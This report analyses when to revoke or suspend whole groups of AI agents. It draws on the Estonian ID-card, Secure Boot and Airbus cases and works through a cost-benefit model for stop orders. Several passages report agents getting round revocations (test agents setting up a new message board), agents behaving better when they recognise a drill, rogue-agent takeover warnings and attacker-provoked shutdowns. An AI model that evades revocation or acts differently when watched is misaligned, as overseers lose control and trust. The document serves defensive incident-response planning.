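An Estonian identity card contains a chip that lets its holder log in to online services and sign documents. For each function, the chip holds a secret private key and a matching public key that other people use to check the login or signature. In 2017 Czech researchers found that a software library on certain chips created weak key pairs. *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (Estonian Information System Authority, 2018) explains that an attacker could eventually have calculated the private key from the public one and impersonated the holder.

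The state could identify the affected cards because a single authority, the Police and Border Guard Board, was responsible for issuing them. The flawed chips were in cards issued from October 2014, so the issue date gave a first list. The public keys also offered an independent check, because the library built each prime number in a key by this formula:

p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

Here M is a product of small primes, while k and a vary. A public key N is the product of two primes of this form, so N and some power of 65537 leave the same remainder when divided by M. Ordinary keys almost never have this property, so anyone with a card's certificate could test the card for the flaw without access to the state's records.

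Estonia had been slower to learn that its cards contained the library. According to Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*, Austria had voided all the certificates that one provider issued before 9 June 2017, and had written to Estonia about it. The warning mentioned a cryptographic library and a card operating system, but the Estonian authority at first decided that it didn't concern Estonian cards. The authority recognised the problem only after the Czech researchers contacted Estonia in late August. A list of the software on each type of card might have helped it recognise the problem when Austria's warning arrived.

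On 3 November 2017 Estonia's Police and Border Guard Board suspended the certificates of 760,000 identity cards as a precaution. The state knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw in their keys. Services stopped accepting the weak keys, but holders still had time to renew their certificates. The cards remained valid as identity and travel documents, so holders lost only the electronic functions.

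Cardholders renewed their cards remotely by downloading the latest ID-card software and following its instructions. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* dates the remote renewals from November 2017 to the end of March 2018. The update replaced the weak keys with elliptic-curve keys, which rely on different mathematics.

According to Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company, designing the repair was fairly quick, but building and testing the card software, adapting the remote update system, and changing service providers' systems to accept the new keys took most of the time. A repaired credential cannot be used until verifiers recognise it, so agents could face similar delays if their new credentials use an unfamiliar format or field.

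By the end of March, holders had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95% of the affected cards in electronic use, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). This implies a total of about 520,000 such cards. The state then revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 cards. About 26,000 of these would have been in electronic use, and the rest belonged to people who never used the electronic functions. The number of cards in a class can therefore greatly overstate how much work a permanent revocation stops.

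In a later review, the authority put the number of flawed cards at 800,000, more than the 760,000 it suspended. Renewed and revoked cards add up to nearly 794,000, so the larger figure seems to be the better estimate of the total. Some holders had probably renewed their cards before the suspension began.

Estonian digital signatures carry a time stamp, so those made before the flaw became known kept their legal force. Agents' actions need time stamps too, so that if an issuer revokes a purchasing agent's credential on Friday, suppliers can still show that an order from Monday was valid.

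### Secure Boot runs out of space

When a computer starts, a feature called Secure Boot checks that each program that helps load the operating system has a trusted signature. A signed program may later turn out to have a security hole, so the computer also keeps a list of signed programs it must refuse. The list identifies each program by a hash of the whole file.

This uses up space quickly when many organisations build their own copies of the same program. GRUB, a program that loads Linux, comes in many versions from different Linux distributors. One flaw in its source code can affect all of them, and each file has its own hash. According to figures quoted in WeLiveSecurity's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, the response to BootHole, a GRUB flaw from 2020, added 150 hashes and three certificates to the list. These took up 10 kB of the 32 kB typically available, so three incidents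 of that size would nearly fill the list.

The replacement is Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), which the proposal, *SBAT.md*, calls "generation number based revocation". The developer who blogs as mjg59 explains that every important boot component has a security generation number in its signed file. When developers fix a serious vulnerability, they raise the number. The computer stores a minimum for each component and rejects any version with a lower number.

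If the repaired GRUB is generation 3, a single short entry requiring at least generation 3 blocks every older build from every distributor, including builds nobody has catalogued. This applies the matching method to boot programs, and it needs no central list of which computer runs which file.

SBAT relies on distributors to change the number correctly. If a distributor fixes a security hole but leaves the old number, computers will refuse its safe program, and if it raises the number without fixing the hole, they will accept a dangerous one. An agent scaffold could carry a similar generation number, which would be easier to use in a revocation order than a list of version names, but someone would have to check that developers raise it for the right reasons.

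The method also can't block programs that predate it. On most Linux computers, shim, a small program signed by Microsoft, performs the check and then starts the Linux boot loader. According to CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, the shim project introduced SBAT. Older copies of shim don't perform the check, so computers still need the list of hashes to block them.

### The August 2024 Linux failures

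On 13 August 2024 Microsoft distributed a Windows update that raised the minimum generations. Microsoft meant to exempt dual-boot computers, which can start either Windows or Linux, because their Linux boot programs might be too old to pass. Its software failed to recognise some of these computers, which could then start Windows but not Linux.

SBAT had correctly identified old boot programs, but there was an error in working out which computers still depended on them. *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions* (Burmashev, 2024) mentions the dual-boot failures as one reason to discuss SBAT, but doesn't count them.

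Turning off Secure Boot undoes the change by deleting the stored minimum generation numbers, as fwupd's *Plugin* notes, but the developers of fwupd, a Linux tool for updating firmware, don't think ordinary users should be asked to do this. They propose that, before raising the minimum, the tool find the boot programs installed on the computer, read their generation numbers and apply the change only if the programs would still start.

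Verifiers could run a similar check before enforcing a group order against agents. The mail service could apply the rule for S 1.8 with T 3.1 to recent requests without blocking any of them, and report which agents it would have refused. If the list included an agent that sends alerts to hospital staff, responders could arrange a substitute before the order took effect. In an emergency they might have only a few minutes for the check, but that would be enough to catch a rule that accidentally covered every agent.

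### The Airbus software rollback, November 2025

On 28 November 2025 Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls of some A320-family aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency order the same day. EASA (2026) later reported that a software update had introduced the weakness, which appeared on JetBlue flight 1230 on 30 October.

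The fault was in the elevator aileron computer, or ELAC, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. According to AeroMorning, only the ELAC B model running software version L104 had the fault. ELAC B was safe with earlier software, and the newer ELAC E wasn't affected. In the worst case, the aircraft's nose could have moved up or down without a command from the pilots.

The emergency order, EASA (2025), applied to every serial number of the listed A319, A320 and A321 models, but required changes only to aircraft that had ELAC B with L104. Airlines could therefore keep flying A320s without that combination. Even so, around 6,000 aircraft were affected, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025).

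Airlines could find the faulty computers by part number. The replacement directive, EASA (2026), gives two part numbers, one for units that can load new software and one for units that can't. The software version alone would have shown which units were faulty but not how to repair them. An agent's credential has a similar gap if it records the scaffold version but not whether the operator can update the scaffold remotely.

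The usual repair was to reinstall the previous software, L103+. ch-aviation reports that this took a few hours at most and that mechanics could do it between flights, though some older aircraft needed new hardware. Airlines had until 30 November, about two days after the order. EASA did not ground the aircraft types, but the work disrupted flights.

In the United States, FAA (2026) required airlines to replace or modify affected computers. It also prevented the fault from returning by barring airlines from installing faulty units on certain aircraft. EASA's 2026 directive also accepts later versions of the computer if they are eligible and don't have the fault, so airlines aren't limited to L103+.

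### How well the comparison fits AI agents

| Case | Shared attribute | Quality of the records | Replacement | Time taken | Collateral shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiCert | Type of DNS check, before the repair | Every certificate listed, but no record of the underscore | New certificate, often installed by hand | Almost five days from notice to full revocation | Certificates with a correct check; number unknown |
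| Estonia | Chip with the flawed library | Complete register of cards, but the state recognised the library late | New keys through a software update | About nine weeks from the researchers' warning to suspension, then almost five months for renewal | Up to 760,000 cards, with no known abuse |
| Secure Boot | Generation below the minimum | Number inside each program, but dual-boot computers hard to recognise | Newer boot program | Takes effect at the next start | Linux on some dual-boot computers; number unknown |
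| Airbus | ELAC B with L104 | Part numbers for each computer | Earlier software, or new hardware | 29 days from the JetBlue event to the order, then about two days to comply | Disrupted flights on aircraft that had shown no fault |

Agents should be quicker to replace than identity cards or aircraft software. An operator can install a repaired scaffold on thousands of machines without calling in a mechanic or asking each user to do anything. But DigiCert's certificates were software too, and replacing them still took days because many customers did it by hand. At the rate DigiCert expected to revoke certificates, revoking 20,000 agents' credentials would take about 22 minutes. Operators who haven't automated their updates would need much longer to get their agents running again.

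It also matters whether a safe version already exists. Airbus could go back to L103+, as OpenAI could go back to an earlier GPT-4o. Estonia had no earlier keys to return to and had to develop new software, as Anthropic had to train a new classifier before Fable 5 returned. If the same malicious email works on every version of a model, a rollback won't help, and agents that read incoming mail could be out of service for weeks.

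Records go out of date faster for agents than for cards or aircraft. A card keeps the same chip for life, and an aircraft keeps the same flight computer until someone replaces it, so EASA could sort aircraft by the configuration they had on 29 November 2025. But a provider may change an agent's model without any action by the operator. If 2% of agents change a relevant component each day, almost 10% of the entries on a five-day-old list will be wrong (1 − 0.98⁵). Issuers would need to keep repeating the search during the incident, or have each agent present current evidence, as boot programs do with their generation numbers.

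Recording what depends on an agent is harder still. DigiCert didn't know which certificates supported critical services, and Microsoft couldn't reliably tell which computers needed an old Linux boot program. Both organisations knew far more about the component they were withdrawing than about its users. With agents, often nobody records even the components, and an issuer may not know whether a shared API key supports a shopping assistant or a hospital's alert system.

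Operators could declare critical uses when they enrol an agent, but every operator would have a reason to call its work critical. The issuer should check these claims before an incident, since DigiCert couldn't assess 500 such claims during its incident. The issuer could also ask each operator to demonstrate its fallback once a year. If the hospital's alerts still reach staff when the agent is off, responders don't need to exempt the agent from a revocation order.

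Unlike certificates or flight computers, agents may also look for a way round a revocation. OpenAI's test agents, for example, had a new message board within days of losing their credentials. The four cases provide little evidence about this problem. They also involved central organisations that could reach most of the class, while people can run agents on open models without going through any issuer.

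These cases are also a biased sample, because in each one someone eventually traced the defect to a component that records or files could identify. When nobody finds the shared component, an incident looks like thousands of separate failures and doesn't become a famous mass revocation. Such incidents may be more common among agents, because their components are poorly recorded.

Estonia's sequence of suspension, renewal and final revocation is probably the most useful one to copy, but it would have to run much faster for agents. Airlines could repair their aircraft over two days because the fault was rare. The 20,000 purchasing agents with S 1.8 and T 3.1 send 10,000 duplicate orders an hour, so a two-day deadline would allow up to 480,000 more. The issuer should suspend those agents at once, then revoke the credentials of only those still unrepaired by a published date.

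## When does stopping a whole group do more good than harm?

Suspending the 20,000 agents with S 1.8 and T 3.1 is easy to justify because all of them have the fault. In most groups, only some agents are doing harm, and suspending the whole group also stops the useful work of the others. Responders have to weigh the harm prevented against the work lost, usually in a hurry and with rough estimates.

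### A rule for deciding

Whether stopping a whole group does more good than harm depends on six quantities. The values below are for an invented example in which a new fault makes some agents on M 4.2 pay fake invoices they receive by email.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for an order against M 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| N | Agents that match the revocation rule | 1,000,000 |
| f | Share of them that are faulty, if responders suspect the right attribute | 0.2% |
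| h | Harm that one faulty agent does in an hour | $2,000 |
| v | Value of one healthy agent's work in an hour | $5 |
| q | Chance that responders suspect the wrong attribute | 0 to begin with |
| T | Hours needed to find and stop the faulty agents one by one | 10 |

To be cautious, assume that an order against the wrong attribute stops no faulty agents at all. Then, on average,

harm prevented per hour = (1 − q) × N × f × h

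work lost per hour = N × [1 − (1 − q) × f] × v

The order is worth giving if the first figure is larger than the second. N appears in both and cancels out, so a group's size alone is not a reason to spare it. With these values, the two figures are equal when one agent in 401 (about 0.25%) is faulty.

Of the million agents on M 4.2, 40,000 also use mail connector T 3.1, and these include 1,900 of the 2,000 faulty ones.

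| Agents on M 4.2 | Number | Faulty | Harm prevented per hour | Work lost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 2,000 (0.2%) | $4.00 million | $4.99 million |
| With T 3.1 | 40,000 | 1,900 (4.75%) | $3.80 million | $0.19 million |
| Without T 3.1 | 960,000 | 100 (0.01%) | $0.20 million | $4.80 million |

Stopping every agent on M 4.2 costs about $1 million an hour more than it saves, while stopping only those with T 3.1 saves 20 times what it costs. Even when the broad order saves more than it costs, responders should judge each extension by what it adds, as in the last row. If each faulty agent did $4,000 of harm an hour, the broad order would prevent $8 million of harm an hour at a cost of $5 million. But extending the order beyond the agents with T 3.1 would account for $4.8 million of that cost and only $0.4 million of the prevented harm.

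The narrow order can also be worth giving when responders are far from sure they have the right attribute. A 6% chance of being right would justify it, though 5% would not. In practice they should want more confidence, because a wrong order lets the harm continue while everyone waits to see whether it has worked. Operators who lose a day's work to a wrong order may also resist the next one.

These hourly figures assume that the faulty agents would otherwise keep running. If responders can find and stop them at a steady rate over T hours, the average faulty agent runs for only T/2 hours. If the suspension lasts D hours, the group order is better when

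(1 − q) × N × f × h × T/2 > N × [1 − (1 − q) × f] × v × D

If T is 10 hours, the narrow order prevents $19 million of harm and is worthwhile as long as the suspension lasts no more than about 100 hours. If responders could find all 1,900 agents in 12 minutes, even a two-hour suspension would only break even. A 19-day suspension, like Fable 5's, would cost $87 million. Responders can avoid most of that cost by releasing agents as they clear them. If they clear the 40,000 steadily over 10 hours, the lost work comes to less than $1 million.

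### When harm spreads or could be catastrophic

Suppose the fake invoices also contain instructions that make an agent forward them to other companies' agents. If the number of faulty agents stayed at 2,000, they would do $16 million of harm in four hours, less than the $20 million cost of stopping all of M 4.2 for that time. If the number doubled every hour, the harm would be $60 million, and stopping all of M 4.2 would be the better choice. The harm and the cost would be about equal if the number grew by 15% an hour.

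If the 100 faulty agents without T 3.1 double every hour, there will be 2,400 of them after about four and a half hours, and the harm they do each hour will match the $4.8 million hourly cost of extending the order. Responders therefore have a few hours to find them individually before extending the order is worthwhile. Growth is hard to measure early on because reports also rise when people first hear about a fault and start checking, so a steady fault can look like a spreading one.

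A small chance of catastrophe can have the same effect. If leaving M 4.2 running has a 1 in 10,000 chance each hour of causing $10 billion of damage, that adds $1 million to the expected hourly harm, just enough to justify the broad order. At 1 in 100,000, it adds only $100,000, and the order still does more harm than good. Nobody can measure such a probability well enough to tell these two apart, so the decision depends on a guess. Stopping agents can also cause a disaster, for example if some of them help to balance an electricity grid, and that risk counts against the order.

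### Costs that a simple count misses

The $5 in the example is an average, and a few agents can account for much of the real cost. If 1% of the million agents each support a service that loses $500 an hour without them, that adds about $5 million an hour and doubles the cost of the broad order.

Saul runs the team that helps Amazon Web Services customers during security incidents. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2025), he describes cases among these customers where containment does more damage than the attacker, because nobody had worked out beforehand which business functions each component supports. In these cases, killing an agent corrupts the records of systems that depend on it, and rolling back a model breaks other services. Saul gives no figures for how often this happens, but his team sees many incidents firsthand.

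A task can also go wrong when a substitute model takes it over. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) simulated 750 provider failures mid-conversation and checked whether the substitute still knew an earlier fact. It did 99.2% of the time when their gateway forwarded the whole conversation, and close to 0% when the gateway forwarded only the latest message. The second result follows from the design and doesn't show how often real gateways lose context. Both researchers work for Metriqual, which sells a gateway that forwards the history. The danger they describe is still plausible, because an agent that has lost half its instructions may carry on with reasonable-looking work, and nobody may notice the mistake until several steps later.

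Some uses can't be captured by an average in dollars. If an agent relays alarms to hospital staff, its operator cares about whether a patient goes without help, and a figure of $5 or even $500 an hour doesn't show that. Responders should look at these uses separately.

The harm per agent stopped also rises with the share of a market that stops. When one pharmacy's agent is down, a customer can usually try another pharmacy, but not if every pharmacy in town uses M 4.2 and an order stops that model. An operator who measured the harm during its own outage would therefore underestimate the harm of a group stop.

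Finally, operators may all move their work to the same substitute. Suppose M 3.9 has capacity for 200,000 agents and already serves 150,000. If operators moved all of M 4.2's work there, M 3.9 could answer only about 17% of requests. This would also disrupt the 150,000 agents it already served, which the order did not cover. M 3.9 would, however, have room for the work of the 40,000 agents with T 3.1.

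Retries make overload worse. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a run of 100 parallel agents whose provider had a momentary fault. Every agent retried after the same fixed interval, so the retries arrived together and exceeded the provider's rate limit each time. A quarter of the requests failed permanently, although the original fault had passed. In the published simulation, the provider accepts 15 requests a minute, so 100 agents would need almost seven minutes to get one request each through, even with perfect queuing. Agents can avoid retrying together by waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay. Operators need to program in these delays before a suspension order, because suspended agents tend to fail, and later return, at the same moment.

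### What outages at AI services show

An outage stops many agents without preventing any harm, so it shows the disruption a broad stop order would cause, apart from any benefit. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared three companies' incident records and found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems for the same 93 minutes on 3 September 2026. The services that failed included Claude's API, Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. An engineer who switched from Claude Code to Codex might have found both down.

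The cause of the outages matters to anyone who relies on a substitute. SpaceX, which runs Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners". According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's data centres. Claude and Grok may therefore have failed together because they shared machines, although no company has confirmed a link. Some users suggested that people leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, but OpenAI blamed a routing error, so ChatGPT's outage is poor evidence that switching brings down substitutes.

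An outage on 2 March 2026 is somewhat better evidence. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* reports that Claude failed after an influx of users leaving ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's defence work. That influx built up over days, whereas a group order could move a million agents within minutes. The failure was also partial. According to tbreak, people couldn't log in and Claude Code stopped, but the main API kept working for developers. An operator's losses therefore depended on how its agents reached the model.

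Other outages show how little warning operators get. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026) records a 35-minute outage on 4 February that included the API. The company posted its first notice 19 minutes in, so an agent that waited for an announcement before switching would have lost more than half of that time. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* describes a longer outage in June 2025, which affected ChatGPT and OpenAI's APIs for over ten hours and led to a surge in searches for alternatives.

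Disruptions seem to be getting more common. Ookla, a company that measures internet services, counted the days on which US users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with a leading AI service. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) gives the totals as six in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. The increase partly reflects growth, since Claude had almost no reports in early 2025. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* says disruption clustered around surges in demand and new model releases. But ChatGPT's typical daily number of reports fell by almost half over the year to April 2026.

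None of these accounts estimates the value of an agent's lost hour, so operators have to estimate v from their own records. An outage is also milder than a suspension. Most operators can wait out three hours, but if a model is suspended for weeks, they have to rebuild their work around another one. An ordered suspension should be easier to handle than an outage in one respect, because whoever gives the order can spread the shutdown over time and warn the substitutes first.

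### Shutdowns that an attacker provokes

If misbehaving agents can trigger a group order, an attacker may make agents misbehave on purpose. Suppose software automatically suspends the 40,000 agents with M 4.2 and T 3.1 once 50 of them have paid fake invoices. An attacker could enrol 50 such agents and have them pay invoices that the attacker wrote, so the money goes back to the attacker. If each agent costs $10 to set up, the attacker spends $500 to cause about $200,000 of lost work an hour. The attacker might be a competitor, or a thief who wants to switch off the agents that watch for break-ins.

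Responders can make this harder by counting affected operators rather than affected agents, and by giving little weight to recently enrolled operators. An attacker can get around both measures by hijacking agents that belong to long-established companies, but then the weakness is real and a suspension may be the right response anyway.

A short automatic suspension, such as 30 minutes, limits the damage from a false alarm, but an attacker can trigger it again as soon as it ends. Requiring a person to approve any repeat within a day would stop this, though it would also slow the response to a real fault that comes back. Making the automatic step milder also helps, because an attacker gains less from triggering a pause on payments than from triggering a complete shutdown.

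### Making an order less costly

A narrower rule usually saves the most, as T 3.1 did in the example, but it leaves some faulty agents running and depends on more fields being correct. An order can also be narrow by stopping only some of what the agents do. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, matches the response to the component at fault. The operator resets an agent's memory if the problem is there, quarantines a faulty data source, and disables tools that agents misuse or limits how often agents can use them.

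Suppose banks capped every agent on M 4.2 at $100 of payments an hour. Each faulty agent's harm would fall from $2,000 to $100, preventing $3.8 million of harm an hour in total. If one healthy agent in 20 needed to pay more and lost all its value, the cap would cost $0.25 million. The cap would then be almost as good as the order against T 3.1, and nobody would need to know which connector an agent uses. But a cap works only if the harm builds up in small amounts that a service can count, so it wouldn't help against an agent that leaks a customer database in one action.

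Read-only agents can look things up and draft documents but can't send, pay or change anything. If healthy agents keep at least a fifth of their value in this state, even an order against all of M 4.2 does at least as much good as harm. But many connectors don't separate permission to read from permission to write, so some agents would have to stop completely. Reading isn't always safe, either. The attacker in the Salesloft Drift case did most of the damage by copying records, and an agent can leak a secret by putting it in the address of a web page it requests. A clerk may also pay a fake invoice that a read-only agent has drafted for approval.

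Responders can give an order in stages. They might stop a random 1% of the agents on M 4.2 for ten minutes, which costs about $8,000 of work, and see which other services fail. This would reveal hidden dependencies before the full order, but not those that matter only later, such as a report that someone needs at the end of the day. Staging suits broad orders of doubtful value and is a poor choice for narrow, well-supported ones. If responders stopped only half of the 40,000 agents with T 3.1 for the first 15 minutes, they would save $24,000 of work but allow $475,000 of harm. The harm would be even greater if the fault were spreading.

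Exempting critical uses can save a lot of money because stopping those agents accounts for so much of the cost. In the example, exempting the 1% whose stoppage costs $500 an hour saves about $5 million an hour. If 0.2% of them have the fault, 20 faulty agents keep running, and the exemption is still worthwhile unless each does more than about $250,000 of harm an hour. That seems unlikely for an agent that books deliveries. An agent that calculates doses of medicine could do far more harm, and its importance makes it both costly to stop and dangerous to leave running. Attackers would also have a reason to target the exempt agents. A person could approve each action an exempt agent takes, but someone who approves hundreds of actions an hour will probably stop reading them.

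Saul recommends preparing a decision tree for each component that lists what the component does for the business, the ways to contain it, the losses each would cause, and who can accept those losses. This gives responders an estimate of v before they need one. A decision tree goes out of date as soon as someone connects the agent to a new service, so operators would have to review it with every change.

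A working substitute reduces the harm from almost any order to stop a group of agents. Gartner's *First Take*, written in response to the AI Kill Switch Act, advises companies to design their agents so that business continues if an AI vendor has to go offline. Ticong suggests testing this by temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and checking that staff can finish the same task without asking for new access, rewriting prompts or waiting for an engineer.

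Such a test can pass on a small scale and miss failures that appear on a larger one. With five conversations at once, Pandey and Singh's test system carried nearly all the context over to the substitute. With 100, only about 28% of the context survived, because the system mixed up the conversations and sent parts of one to the model answering another. Every request registered as successful, so ordinary monitoring didn't detect the problem. A purchasing agent with this fault could order one customer's goods for another. A substitute may also have the same weakness as the original model, or run in the same data centre.

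Stand-down drills, like Tsipursky's exercise with queued actions, test the stop. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that an organisation should give agents no access to its systems until they have passed one. The drill should involve several agents working together, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted as a group in ways that tests of single agents would have missed.

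The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly exercises in which staff talk through a scenario, along with technical drills that measure how long containment takes. The discussions take little effort and help people learn their roles, but they can't reveal that a gateway has failed to enforce an order. A live drill can, but a drill with a dozen agents won't reveal an overload, and one with a million would disrupt as much work as a real order. An agent might also recognise a drill and behave better than usual, so staff should rely on whether the services block the agent rather than whether it obeys.

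### Broad orders, single agents or small groups

People who favour broad, early action usually have the worst cases in mind. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that several Anthropic researchers warned in September 2026 that AI acting outside human control could destroy humanity. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said swarms of rogue agents could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. An article on the website of Ted Lieu's office presents the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to such risks.

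If these warnings are even slightly likely to be right, the decision rule favours stopping early. Operators can restart agents they stopped by mistake, but they can't undo a disaster, and by the time responders have good evidence, they may be unable to contain a fast-spreading fault. However, the order might not work. Axios notes that no single off button exists, because powerful systems run across many computers. An order that withdraws credentials might also miss a rogue agent with stolen passwords or its own copy of a model. The order would then interrupt useful work without necessarily preventing harm. The case for a broad order is therefore stronger when the dangerous agents run on a company's own servers, where the company can cut them off from the model.

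The case for stopping single agents comes largely from companies that sell tools to do it. JetStream's chief executive, Raj Rajamani, told Help Net Security that only 17% of organisations run AI at production scale, and that fear of disrupting other systems is one of the main reasons companies hold back. MuleSoft, which also sells a kill switch, promises to contain one rogue agent while the twelve good ones beside it keep running. Customers can apply the switch to a request, a session, an agent instance or a whole tenant (one customer's entire set-up). They can't apply it to a model or scaffold version, so a customer that wanted to stop every agent on a particular version would have to find those agents first.

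These vendors gain when buyers worry about shutting down healthy agents along with faulty ones, and each product controls only the buyer's own agents, so the vendors have a reason to present runaway agents as a problem for each company to solve alone. Their argument is still right for many incidents. If one agent goes wrong because someone gave it bad instructions, stopping any others only does harm. The argument is weaker when 2,000 agents at hundreds of companies share a fault, because each company has to notice its own faulty agents before it can stop them.

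Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga makes a similar objection in Cybernews. CrowdStrike's kill switch can end an agent's program, keep it from restarting and cut off its network access, but Parnes says the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time. Mitiga sells detection, so he has an interest in saying so, but most of the harm in the duplicate-order example did occur before engineers identified the faulty combination. An opinion piece in TechInformed goes further and argues that a company that needs a kill switch has already made a mistake, because a well-governed agent never gets a task it shouldn't do. That doesn't help with the fake invoices, because paying invoices is the agent's job and its permissions don't distinguish fake ones from real ones.

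Brian Trzupek proposes dividing agents into small groups, an approach that falls between these positions. He told IT Brew that a company whose staff build agents on Amazon's Bedrock platform could give each agent workload its own identity, then use Bedrock's existing controls to limit or revoke that workload's access. DigiCert, where he works, sells digital identities for people and machines, so the advice suits its business. Companies can also follow the advice now, without waiting for new standards.

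The benefit of stopping whole groups depends on how operators form them. Suppose operators divide the million agents on M 4.2 into 2,000 groups of 500. If they assign agents at random, about 63% of the groups will contain at least one of the 2,000 faulty agents. Stopping all those groups would prevent $4 million of harm an hour and cost about $3.2 million. If they group agents by connector instead, the 40,000 agents with T 3.1 fill 80 groups. Stopping those would prevent $3.8 million of harm and cost $0.19 million, the same as the narrow order.

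The 100 faulty agents without T 3.1 would be scattered among the other groups. Stopping a group of 500 to catch one faulty agent prevents $2,000 of harm an hour but costs $2,495, so it isn't worth it. It would be worth it for groups of 400 or fewer.

Dividing agents into small groups doesn't help a company recognise a shared fault when only two or three of its own agents have it. If the 2,000 faulty agents belong to 800 companies, someone still has to collect reports from those companies and tell each one which of its groups to stop.
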